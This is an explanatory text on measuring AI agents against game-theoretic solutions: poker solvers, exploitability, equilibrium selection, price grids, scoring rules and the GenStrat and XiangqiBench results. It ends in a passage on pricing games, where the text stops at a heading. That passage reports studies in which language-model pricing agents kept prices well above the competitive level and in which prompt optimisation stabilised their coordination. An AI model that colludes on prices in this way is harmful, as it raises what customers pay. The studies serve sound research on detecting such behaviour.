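In poker, players act without seeing each other's cards. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree of deals and moves, and group the points that a player cannot tell apart into information sets. A program could list every complete plan, build a payoff table and solve it as above, but the list grows too fast. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards that has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ plans.

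The sequence form replaces plans with sequences of a player's own actions. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single bet, an opening player who holds a queen can bet or pass. After a pass, the opponent may bet, and the player then has to call or fold. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the player's own choices follow each sequence:

bet + pass = 1

pass-then-call + pass-then-fold = pass

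*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (2014) describes the rule that the probability flowing out of an information set equals the probability of playing to reach it. If "pass" has probability 0.8 and "pass-then-call" has probability 0.2, the player calls a quarter of the time when facing a bet after passing. The opening player in Kuhn poker has 64 complete plans but only 12 of these sequences. Against any given opponent, the expected payoff is linear in the sequence probabilities, so linear programming works again.

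The method requires perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets anything they knew. For two-player zero-sum games, the computing time then grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. But *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that the problem is hard for general-sum games and games with more than two players.

### Learning an equilibrium by playing

The simplest simulation is iterated best response, in which players take turns switching to a best response to the other's current strategy. If neither wants to switch after the program has considered every available strategy, they are in equilibrium by definition. In the auction above, this takes one step, because v/2 is the best response to an opponent who bids any fixed fraction of its value that is at least half. In ordinary matching pennies, the process never ends. Odd switches to tails to avoid matching,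 Even switches to tails to match, Odd switches back to heads, and so on. But over a full cycle each player shows heads half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) systematically uses such averages. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* for games too large for linear programming. Two copies of the program play each other repeatedly. At every information set, each copy keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than its actual strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If raising, calling and folding have totals of 3, 1 and −2, it next raises with probability 3/4, calls with probability 1/4 and never folds. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights these totals by the probability that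 the cards and the opponent would have led to that point if the player had been trying to reach it.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping these local regrets small keeps the player's overall regret small. Overall regret is how much more, on average, the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's past play. That strategy is also the best response to the opponent's average strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the players' payoffs cancel when their regrets are added, so the sum equals the total that best responders could gain against the two average strategies. If each player's regret is below ε, the average strategies are therefore within 2ε of an equilibrium. The guaranteed bound shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many.

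### Exploitability as a certificate

A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. In the matching pennies game with the larger prize, suppose a solver returned p = 0.3 instead of 1/3. Even would average 0.2 against heads and 0.4 against tails, so the worst case is 0.2 and the exploitability is 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13 pennies. Computing this requires only finding the opponent's best response to one known strategy, which is much easier than solving the game. The method works regardless of how the solver found the strategy.

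Bowling and colleagues relied on such a check when they solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. They ran CFR+, a variant of CFR, for 68.5 days on 200 computers. The theory behind CFR applies to the average strategy, but they measured the average as more exploitable than the current strategy, so they kept the current one. That strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. They also did the same calculation separately for each seat and found that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind to the dealer.

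They called the game essentially solved because nobody could detect an error that small in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about 5,000 thousandths of a big blind. At 95 percent confidence, that player couldn't distinguish an edge from luck if it were below about 1.64 × 5,000/√61,000,000, or 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

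How accurate an answer key must be depends on the gap between the agents being compared. If an approximate key is exploitable by 5 points per game, an agent that happens to hit on its weakness could win up to that much, while one that plays the true equilibrium might only break even. The key could then rank a lucky agent above a perfect one. Shadarevian and colleagues measured a gap of 0.88 chips per deal between the weakest and strongest models. A key exploitable by 0.01 chips per deal would show that gap clearly, but one exploitable by half a chip could distort much of it.

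The best response must also be computed in the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues made poker tractable by grouping similar hands, and within that simplified game their strategy was exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. They warned that this did not limit its losses to opponents who could tell the grouped hands apart. Bowling and colleagues later used the full game to measure the University of Alberta's competition programs from 2007 to 2011, all built with variants of CFR. The programs were exploitable by 106 to 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the big blind equals the small bet.

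### Learners that settle in the wrong place

The guarantee for CFR's averages depends on the game being zero-sum. Pricing is not zero-sum, because two sellers can both profit from high prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, construct a pattern in which two sellers always match each other's price, which is usually high and occasionally far higher. Neither would have earned more on average with any single fixed price, so neither has any regret. But the pattern is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, since a seller would gain by undercutting whenever the price is the usual high one. Nisan and Zerah prove that learners with no regret in this sense can sustain such patterns at arbitrarily high prices.

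Something similar happens with ordinary software. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payoffs are high or still uncertain, stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the price ceiling (1). A researcher who looked only for stable prices might have mistaken 0.93 for the solution.

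Bichler and colleagues also computed NashConv, the total that the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. It was 217 profit units for the UCB pair and at most 7.1 in 25 of the 28 markets. Stable behaviour shows only that the algorithms have stopped changing. To find out whether they have reached an equilibrium, the evaluator has to freeze their strategies and look for profitable deviations. (High prices that fail this test for a single round may still be an equilibrium of the repeated game, where sellers can punish undercutting.)

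### When a game has several equilibria

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch hares alone. Hares are harder to catch if both go after them.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in earns 4 instead of 3. If the other goes for hares, doing the same earns 2 instead of 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 2/3. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns an average of 4p and hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which are equal at p = 2/3. Each hunter's expected payoff is 4 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and about 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

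Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the others, here the one where both players hunt stag. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric two-by-two game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Stag earns 2 and hare earns 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag is worth choosing only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to choose it.

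An agent that hunts hare is therefore wrong under one rule and right under the other, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which rule to use. Two agents can also follow different equilibria and end up in neither. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3.

In this stag hunt, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* would use both agents hunting hare as the baseline, with a joint payoff of 4. Two agents that hunt stag earn 8 and get the top score of +1 for "beating Nash", although they are playing a Nash equilibrium. A pair that follows the mixed equilibrium averages 5.33 and scores a third. The scale measures how well agents coordinate, and a positive score does not mean they departed from equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because all their equilibria have the same value and a player can use the strategy from any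 of them.

### Rounding prices to a grid

A formula usually assumes that firms can set any price, whereas an experiment has agents choose from a list. Suppose two firms sell identical products and have the same unit cost, and customers all buy from the firm with the lower price or split evenly if the prices are equal. If firms can set any price and both charge the same amount above cost, either one can nearly double its sales by charging slightly less. The only equilibrium price is therefore the unit cost.

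When prices lie on a grid, the smallest possible price cut is one step. Suppose two firms both charge k steps of size d above cost. A firm that keeps this price earns kd/2 per customer in the market, while a firm that undercuts by one step earns (k − 1)d, which is more only if k is above 2. The two firms are therefore in equilibrium when both price at cost, one step above it or two steps above it. With more than two firms, each has a smaller share of the customers at the shared price, so it has more to gain by undercutting, and *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that the equilibrium two steps above cost disappears.

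With a cost of $2 and whole-dollar prices up to $10, the equilibrium prices are $2, $3 and $4. If every customer buys at any price up to $10, two firms that charge $4 make a quarter of the profit they could make together at $10. An evaluator who relied on the continuous formula would report partial collusion, even though each firm is playing a best response in a single round.

Finer grids reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes a market with a cost of 2 and 100 evenly spaced prices from 0.01 to 10. The market has equilibria at 2.0282 and 2.1291, and each firm earns more than four times as much in the second. Nisan and Zerah studied sellers of slightly different products, who keep some customers when undercut. They proved that repeatedly eliminating dominated prices leaves only those within two grid steps of the continuous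 equilibrium. The grid's range also matters. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023) raised the minimum price to 4 in a price game with two equilibria, which made both unreachable.

A grid can also destroy the equilibrium that a formula predicts. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020), in *The importance of being discrete*, studied first-price auctions in which values and bids are whole numbers, all values are equally likely and nobody wins a tie. With two bidders the formula survives almost intact, as there are exactly two symmetric equilibria in pure strategies: bid half the value rounded down, or half the value rounded up. (They exclude weakly dominated strategies, which can never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.)

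With three bidders and values that go up to at least 4, no such equilibrium exists. Bidders with values of 2 and 3 must bid 1 and 2, so a bidder with a value of 4 must bid 2 or 3, but would gain by switching from either bid to the other. If the rule is to bid 2, that bid beats both rivals when their values are between 0 and 2, so its expected profit is proportional to 2 × 3² = 18. Bidding 3 would beat every value up to 4 and earn at least 1 × 5² = 25. If the rule is to bid 3, that bid beats only values up to 3 and earns 1 × 4² = 16, while bidding 2 would earn 18.

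The continuous formula may still be a good approximate key on a fine grid, where a bidder gains little by departing from it. An evaluator can check this by computing the gain. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon also show how to make the formula exact. For uniform values, the experimenter draws the n bidders' values from the multiples of n, allows only bids that are multiples of n − 1, and lets nobody win a tie. With three bidders, the correct bids for values of 3, 6 and 9 are then 2, 4 and 6, which match the formula.

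## Measuring how far play is from the solution

An evaluator with an accurate solution still has to decide how to measure an agent's distance from it. If the equilibrium bid in an auction is 50, a bid of 60 is 20 percent too high but may cost the bidder only 4 percent of its expected profit. Evaluators mostly use five scoring rules, which can rank the same players in opposite orders. The rules are based on whether the agent's actions match the solution's, how far its action frequencies are from the solution's, its regret, its exploitability, and what it wins or loses against an equilibrium player.

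### Five scores for four poker players

Kuhn poker, the three-card game with a single bet described earlier, is small enough that all five scores can be worked out by hand. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one of the three cards (a jack, a queen and a king). A bet or a call adds one more chip to the pot, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each number α from 0 to 1/3. The player bets a jack with probability α, as a bluff, and bets a king with probability 3α. It always passes with a queen, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. Because the player bets kings three times as often as jacks, an opponent with a queen loses the same amount on average by folding or calling. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips from a jack a quarter of the time and loses 2 to a king the rest of the time, for an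 average loss of 1. Whatever α is, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average in equilibrium, and no opponent can make it lose more.

Suppose a solver returns the equilibrium with α = 1/3 and the evaluator uses it as the key. In action matching, the evaluator checks whether the key ever takes the player's action in the same situation. Total variation distance, a common measure for comparing frequencies, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A player who never bets a jack is 1/3 away from a key that bets it a third of the time. The distances below are for the opening move, averaged over the three cards.

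| First player | Cards on which every opening action matches | Distance from the key | Regret against, and extra loss to, an equilibrium opponent | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the key (α = 1/3) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the key, but bets every jack | 3 of 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Follows α = 0, but bets a third of its jacks | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Follows α = 0, so it never bets first | 2 of 3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

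Of the three players that depart from the key, the one who never bets first is the furthest from it but plays perfectly, while the one who bets every jack is the closest and the easiest to exploit. An evaluator who wants to use frequencies therefore has to measure the distance to the nearest equilibrium in the whole family. Checking each frequency separately against its permitted range is not enough. The player in the third row bets a third of the jacks and none of the kings, which are both equilibrium frequencies but belong to different equilibria. An opponent who notices that this player bets only jacks will call every time.

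Regret is the payoff an action loses compared with the best action available, given a model of the opponent. When the modeled opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, none of these players has any regret. With a jack, passing loses the 1 chip already in the pot. Betting loses 2 chips if the opponent has the king. If the opponent has the queen, it calls a third of the time, so the bet breaks even on average. Overall, betting also loses an average of 1 chip, so the player has no regret however often it bluffs.

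Exploitability shows the difference because it assumes an opponent who exploits the player's habits. If the player bets every jack and every king, an opponent with a queen should always call, which raises the player's loss from 1/18 to 5/18 of a chip per hand. But the evaluator needs to know the probability of each action the player could take in every situation, and the result measures losses against an opponent the player may never meet.

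Playing matches against an equilibrium strategy requires much less information. On average, the payoff an agent loses in these matches equals the sum of the regrets of its decisions, so this method misses the same mistakes that regret does. Its results also depend on the luck of the cards.

### Bids or dollars

Experimental economists argued for years over whether to measure errors by actions or by payoffs. The argument began with first-price auctions, in which people persistently bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts. James Cox, Vernon Smith and their co-authors attributed this to risk aversion in a series of papers in the 1980s. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) objected that they had measured deviations in bids, when expected payoffs were a more natural measure. He concluded that the evidence from payoffs was too weak to reject the simple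 equilibrium models.

The two-bidder auction with values between 0 and 1 shows why the choice matters. The rival follows the equilibrium derived earlier and bids half its value, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b, and the expected profit is

2b(v − b)

The equilibrium bid of 0.5v earns 0.5v². Bidding 0.6v earns 2 × 0.6v × 0.4v = 0.48v², so bidding 20 percent too high reduces profit by 4 percent. A bid of (0.5 + d)v reduces profit by a fraction 4d², which means that halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Harrison's argument became known as the flat maximum critique because payoffs change so little near the best bid.

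The 4 percent figure holds only for values up to 5/6. Above that, 0.6v exceeds the rival's highest possible bid of 0.5, so the bidder is certain to win and pays more than it needs to. At a value of 1 the loss is 20 percent, and averaged over all values it is about 8 percent.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, rejected both Harrison's method and his conclusion. They argued in part that a loss of utility can't be called small, because utility has no absolute scale. In expected-utility theory, multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. This objection matters for a theory of what people want, but it matters less to an evaluator who has told an agent to maximise chips and wants to know how many it lost.

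Cox and colleagues' complaint about medians applies to any evaluator, because a median can hide a few large losses among many small ones. Harrison reported only the median loss, but the median bid in an auction seldom wins, so errors in it cost the bidder little. Cox and colleagues quoted the economist Daniel Friedman, who pointed out that by Harrison's reasoning misbehaviour would be negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random between zero and their valuations.

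The losses were not small in dollars. In one series of experiments, Cox and colleagues calculated that subjects would have earned an average of $48.42 per session with risk-neutral bidding, but they earned $22.48. In a session with higher pay, the figures were $119.28 and $42.30. These comparisons seem to assume that everyone bids the risk-neutral amount. If so, they include the losses bidders cause one another. If both bidders in the example bid 0.6v, each earns 20 percent less than in equilibrium, but neither could raise their own profit by more than about 4 percent by changing their bid, and Harrison was asking about this possible gain.

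The most direct evidence against Harrison came from experiments that raised the stakes. If people overbid because the error is cheap, they should stop when it becomes expensive. Cox and his co-authors tripled the winners' profits in some experiments and multiplied them by as much as 20 in others. Bids stayed above the risk-neutral level, and at the higher multiples they rose slightly, though not significantly. Flatness alone also makes it hard to explain the direction of the errors. In the example, bidding 0.4v costs the same 4 percent as bidding 0.6v, so careless bidders should err about equally in both directions. *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited* (Grimm and Engelmann, 2004) credits this point to Friedman and notes that losses were almost symmetric in most of the relevant experiments.

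In a later experiment, reported in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (2002), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey compared two auctions that had the same equilibrium but differed in how much overbidding cost. People overbid in both, but more in the auction where it cost less. The cost of an error therefore affects how often people make it, as Harrison's argument implies, but something else also pushes bids upward.

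Risk aversion may explain only part of the overbidding, or none of it. John Kagel and Alvin Roth objected in 1992 that people also bid too much in second-price auctions, where risk aversion should make no difference. Cox and colleagues answered that they had never relied on risk aversion alone and had already tested a model in which people enjoy winning. *Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 2008) surveys what followed. In one experiment, the people who seemed most risk-averse in an auction seemed least risk-averse in another standard test. In another, bidders with high valuations overbid less when the experimenters told them their chances of winning. Grimm and Engelmann sold two identical items at a time, and each bidder made two bids. Any risk-averse bidder should have made both bids above the risk-neutral equilibrium, but the lower bid was below it 58 percent of the time.

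Measuring mistakes in payoffs still requires knowing the player's preferences. In Cox and colleagues' model of risk aversion, a bidder facing N − 1 rivals bids (N − 1)v/(N − 1 + r), where r is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and smaller for a more cautious one. With two bidders and r = 2/3, the formula gives a bid of 0.6v. This bid lowers the bidder's expected profit by 4 percent, but it is the best bid given the bidder's risk aversion.

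The gap can be much larger in other games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, gave each player a safe action, which paid 160 or 200, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370. Row players chose the safe action 47 percent of the time, although it paid an average of 186 against the column players' actual mix of choices, compared with 244 for the risky one. Measured in money, every safe choice has a regret of 58, yet a model with moderate risk aversion and some random error predicted the choices well.

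### Why two-player zero-sum games suit a key best

In an auction, a bidder's earnings also depend on how badly its rival plays. If the rival bids 0.6v instead of 0.5v, the bidder's best response is still to bid half its own value, but that bid earns a sixth less than in equilibrium. An evaluator who looked only at earnings would fault the bidder for the rival's mistake.

Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. The theorem states that

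max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

These are the floor and the cap from the linear programs above. The floor is the most the first player can guarantee itself, and the cap is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. The two are equal, and that number is the value of the game.

An equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, because one player's gain is the other's loss. This means an opponent's best response is also the reply that hurts the player most. In equilibrium the opponent is already using that reply, so no other reply can leave the player worse off.

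The argument fails when the players' interests partly coincide. In the stag hunt, both hunters going for the stag is an equilibrium, but if one switches to hares, that hunter does worse and the other's payoff falls from 4 to 0. The argument also fails when there is a third player. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, the second player can move chips from one opponent to the other while all three remain in equilibrium.

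If an agent in a two-player zero-sum game loses more than the game's value to an equilibrium strategy over enough deals, its own choices must be at fault. Drawing an unlucky opponent or expecting a different equilibrium cannot explain the result. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess how other players will behave.

### Perfect opponents in GenStrat

Shadarevian and colleagues ran the fullest test of language models against such keys. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches in the 50 generated betting games of their GenStrat benchmark. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The strongest model, gpt-6-astra, finished about 3.3 chips per game ahead of the weakest, llama-3.3-70b.

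In 1,080 matches against equilibrium play on the 27 solved games, the five frontier models (the most advanced ones) roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.24 to +0.28, so the matches alone can't rule out a true average loss of a fifth of a chip per deal.

Scoring each decision by its regret is more precise because it removes the luck of the deal. Regret is the number of chips the chosen action gives up if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. It was calculated for 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. Gpt-6-astra had zero regret in 99.1 percent of its decisions, and in at least 98.6 percent at every level of difficulty. The share of decisions with zero regret fell from 98 percent in the easiest third of the games to 93 percent in the hardest third for the frontier models together, and from 89 to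 69 percent for the weakest models.

These figures give little information about the hardest games, because the researchers could score decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third. In the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips per game, compared with 3.3 across all 50.

A model with zero regret against an equilibrium opponent may still be exploitable by a cleverer one, as is the Kuhn player who bets every jack. To test for this, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play is random. None of the models reproduced the equilibrium's mix of actions. The strongest models nearly always chose the more common equilibrium action, and gpt-6-astra changed its answer in only 9 percent of these situations.

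They measured the gap with total variation distance, after a correction for the small number of answers. A perfect coin-flipper who answers ten times will be 0.12 away from an even split on average, purely by chance, so they subtracted the distance that a perfect mixer would show. Gpt-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium, at 0.07, with an interval that just reaches zero. Gpt-6-astra was at 0.19, about the same as deepseek-v3.1 at 0.18, although deepseek-v3.1 finished ninth in the tournament. (The three Google models tested with a fixed random seed repeated their answers for that reason alone, so their distances mean little.)

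An opponent who knew how a model departed from the equilibrium in these situations could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from gpt-6-astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. This calculation assumes that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so it measures the loss from poor mixing in these situations, not the exploitability of the model's whole strategy. Measuring overall exploitability would have required estimating each model's probabilities in every situation in the game.

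### Whether models can randomise

A model that always gives the same answer may have failed to identify randomising as the right strategy, or it may have identified the strategy but failed to carry it out. Language models are poor at producing random choices. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, several models almost always picked the first-listed action. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the two abilities by giving the model a random choice and letting it decide whether to use it.

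In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players secretly pick an unused horse, and the faster horse wins the point. Picking at random is an equilibrium because, against an opponent who does so, each horse is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's remaining horses, so the order in which a player runs its horses makes no difference.

The game is an extreme example of regret's weakness. Every strategy has zero regret against the random player, even running the horses from fastest to slowest. An opponent who knew that order would lose the first round by running its slowest horse against the fastest, then win the other six by one unit of speed each.

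Yang tested five models from 2025. The weaker ones mostly ignored the random suggestion, whatever the prompt contained. The stronger ones often followed it when the prompt stated that uniform random choice was the equilibrium, but less so when the prompt encouraged clever tactics. They also stopped following it against weak opponents, whose predictable play they could exploit. A scoring rule based on frequencies would lower their scores for this, even though it won them points. The evidence is modest, since each pair of models played only ten tournaments. Yang's measure detects only use of the supplied suggestion, so a model that randomised by another method would look as if it had not randomised.

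An agent that can run code can easily produce random numbers, so it is more useful to test whether it decides to use them. GenStrat suggests that this decision matters little in single deals against strangers, because the opponent never sees enough play to find a pattern. It would matter more in a long series against the same opponent.

### The right first move and the whole game

In games such as chess, the best move need not be random, so action matching might seem safest there. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested it in Chinese chess with XiangqiBench, a set of 119 endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. Twelve language models played each position three times against a strong engine. The researchers had also stored a search program's preferred first move for each position.

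When they could see the board and the legal moves, the models played the stored move in 26.1 percent of trials, compared with 3.3 percent for random legal moves. But they won only 13.9 percent of the games they began this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the stored move in 45.1 percent of its trials and won 22.1 percent of them, while GPT-5.5 played it in 42.9 percent and won 9.0 percent. Scoring only the first move would have put Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at about twice its actual win rate, and GPT-5.5's at about five times.

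Part of the reason is that the attacker has to find five moves in a row in the median position. A player with an independent 90 percent chance of finding each move would win only 59 percent of the time. The models also often mispredicted the defender's replies. They could try out a line of play on a copy of the board, choosing the defender's moves themselves, but in about half of the comparable cases the defending engine replied differently.

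Matching a single stored move can also be too strict, because some positions may have more than one winning move. Of the 178 games the models won with the board in view, 23 began with a move other than the stored one. Scoring the final result avoids both errors but takes more trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro won at least once on 46 positions but won all three attempts on only seven of them, so Chai and colleagues recommend reporting how reliably an agent wins as well as how many positions it wins at least once.

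### Beating a weak opponent

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff but may earn no more than that against an opponent who plays badly. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker calls every bet when holding a queen but otherwise plays the equilibrium. The first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand with any of its equilibrium strategies, because it loses as much by bluffing with jacks as it gains by betting kings. If it bets every king and never bluffs, it wins 1/18 instead. However, that is not an equilibrium strategy, and an opponent who folds queens to every bet can exploit it.

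Shadarevian and colleagues tested this second skill with programmed opponents. Three language models wrote complete strategies for both seats of 20 games, and a game engine played them. Some players were shown the opposing program in their prompt, and they scored 0.72 chips more per game than the others on the same deals, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

For five solved games, the researchers computed the best and worst possible responses to each program and scored the models' results from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

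| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from sampling error. The two stronger models exploited the programs almost perfectly when they could read the programs and much less well when they could not. Llama-3.3-70b scored the same either way. A match against the equilibrium would not have measured this ability, since an equilibrium opponent has no weaknesses to exploit. The hidden condition does not show whether a model can learn an opponent's habits, because each match lasted only one deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

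In one of GenStrat's three-card games, the model that best matched the equilibrium lost heavily by following it. In equilibrium, a player bets a king, bluffs with a jack with probability 9/13, and is indifferent between calling and folding with a queen. Gpt-6-astra worked this out in its reasoning and bluffed against llama-3.3-70b, which called with the queen every time, so gpt-6-astra lost six chips on each bluff. It ranked first overall but finished 0.95 chips below the average model on this game. Scored against the equilibrium, both the bluff and the call would have had zero regret.

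## Pricing games and the collusion index

Pricing games are not zero-sum, because two sellers can both earn more than their equilibrium profit by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Economists therefore treat the one-round equilibrium as the competitive outcome and usually use the collusion index to measure how far sellers' profits have moved from that outcome towards those of a monopoly.

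### The market and its two benchmarks

In the standard test, a few firms with similar products set prices at the same time, round after round. In each round, every buyer chooses one of the products or buys nothing. With two firms, a logit formula gives firm 1's share of the buyers:

s₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When μ is small, a small price difference makes many buyers switch. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

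If a unit costs c to make, firm 1 earns (p₁ − c)s₁ per potential buyer. When it raises its price slightly, it gains in proportion to s₁, the buyers who stay. It also loses buyers at the rate s₁(1 − s₁)/μ, and each of them was worth p₁ − c. At the best price, the gain and the loss are equal:

s₁ = (p₁ − c)s₁(1 − s₁)/μ

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both firms charge the same price p and have the same share s, so this becomes

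p = c + μ/(1 − s)

A monopolist that owned both firms would raise both prices together. Buyers would then have no reason to switch from one product to the other, and each product would lose buyers only at the rate s(1 − 2s)/μ, where 1 − 2s is the share who buy nothing. The same steps give the joint-monopoly price:

p = c + μ/(1 − 2s)

The share s depends on p, so a computer has to solve both conditions numerically. With the usual values of a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25, the Nash price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Each firm earns 0.223 per potential buyer at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

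In a single round, with no threat of later punishment, each firm has a reason to undercut the monopoly price of 1.925. If its rival charges that price, a firm earns the most by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit to 0.412 and leaves the rival with 0.201.

### The collusion index

The collusion index rescales the average profit per firm, π, so that the Nash profit is 0 and the monopoly profit is 1:

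index = (π − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Some researchers put prices into the same formula instead of profits. The table shows both versions when the two firms charge the same price.

| Price charged by both | Profit per firm | Index on profit | Index on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.146 | −0.68 | −0.38 |
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
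| 2.35 | 0.223 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| 2.50 | 0.160 | −0.55 | 2.27 |

At 1.70, the firms have raised their prices halfway to the monopoly level but already collect 71 percent of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its peak. Researchers who use different versions of the index can therefore report quite different numbers for the same market.

Raising prices above the monopoly price reduces profit because buyers leave the market. Once both firms charge more than about 2.35, each earns less than in the Nash equilibrium and the profit index turns negative, as it also does when both charge less than the Nash price. An evaluator who sees only an index of −0.55 therefore cannot tell whether prices are below the Nash price or far above the monopoly price.

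### From Q-learning to language models

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors introduced this test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much present and future profit each price will bring in each situation. Nobody programmed the sellers to cooperate, but according to Nisan and Zerah's summary, they typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They also learned to answer a price cut with low prices and then return to the high price.

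Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so firms had little reason to adopt it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into the same market, where it needed no special training. In each round, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The agent was told to maximise long-run profit, but was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was also a computer program.

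The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. One was an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other was a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash level. With the profitability prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded it. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 0.286, which gives a collusion index of 0.55. The reminder contained nothing new to the model, because agents with the profitability prompt said yes all 20 times they were asked directly whether a lower price would sell more.

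In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability condition with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 0.272, so the index was about 0.70 measured by price but 0.43 measured by profit. If both firms had always charged 1.79, the profit index would have been 0.89. The much lower actual figure means that prices varied widely between runs, rounds or firms.

The index can also miss a change in how sellers coordinate. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model analyzed the records of simulated markets and rewrote the agents' shared instructions three times. Prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to its own monopoly benchmark, but total profit did not change significantly.

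### Markets with different models

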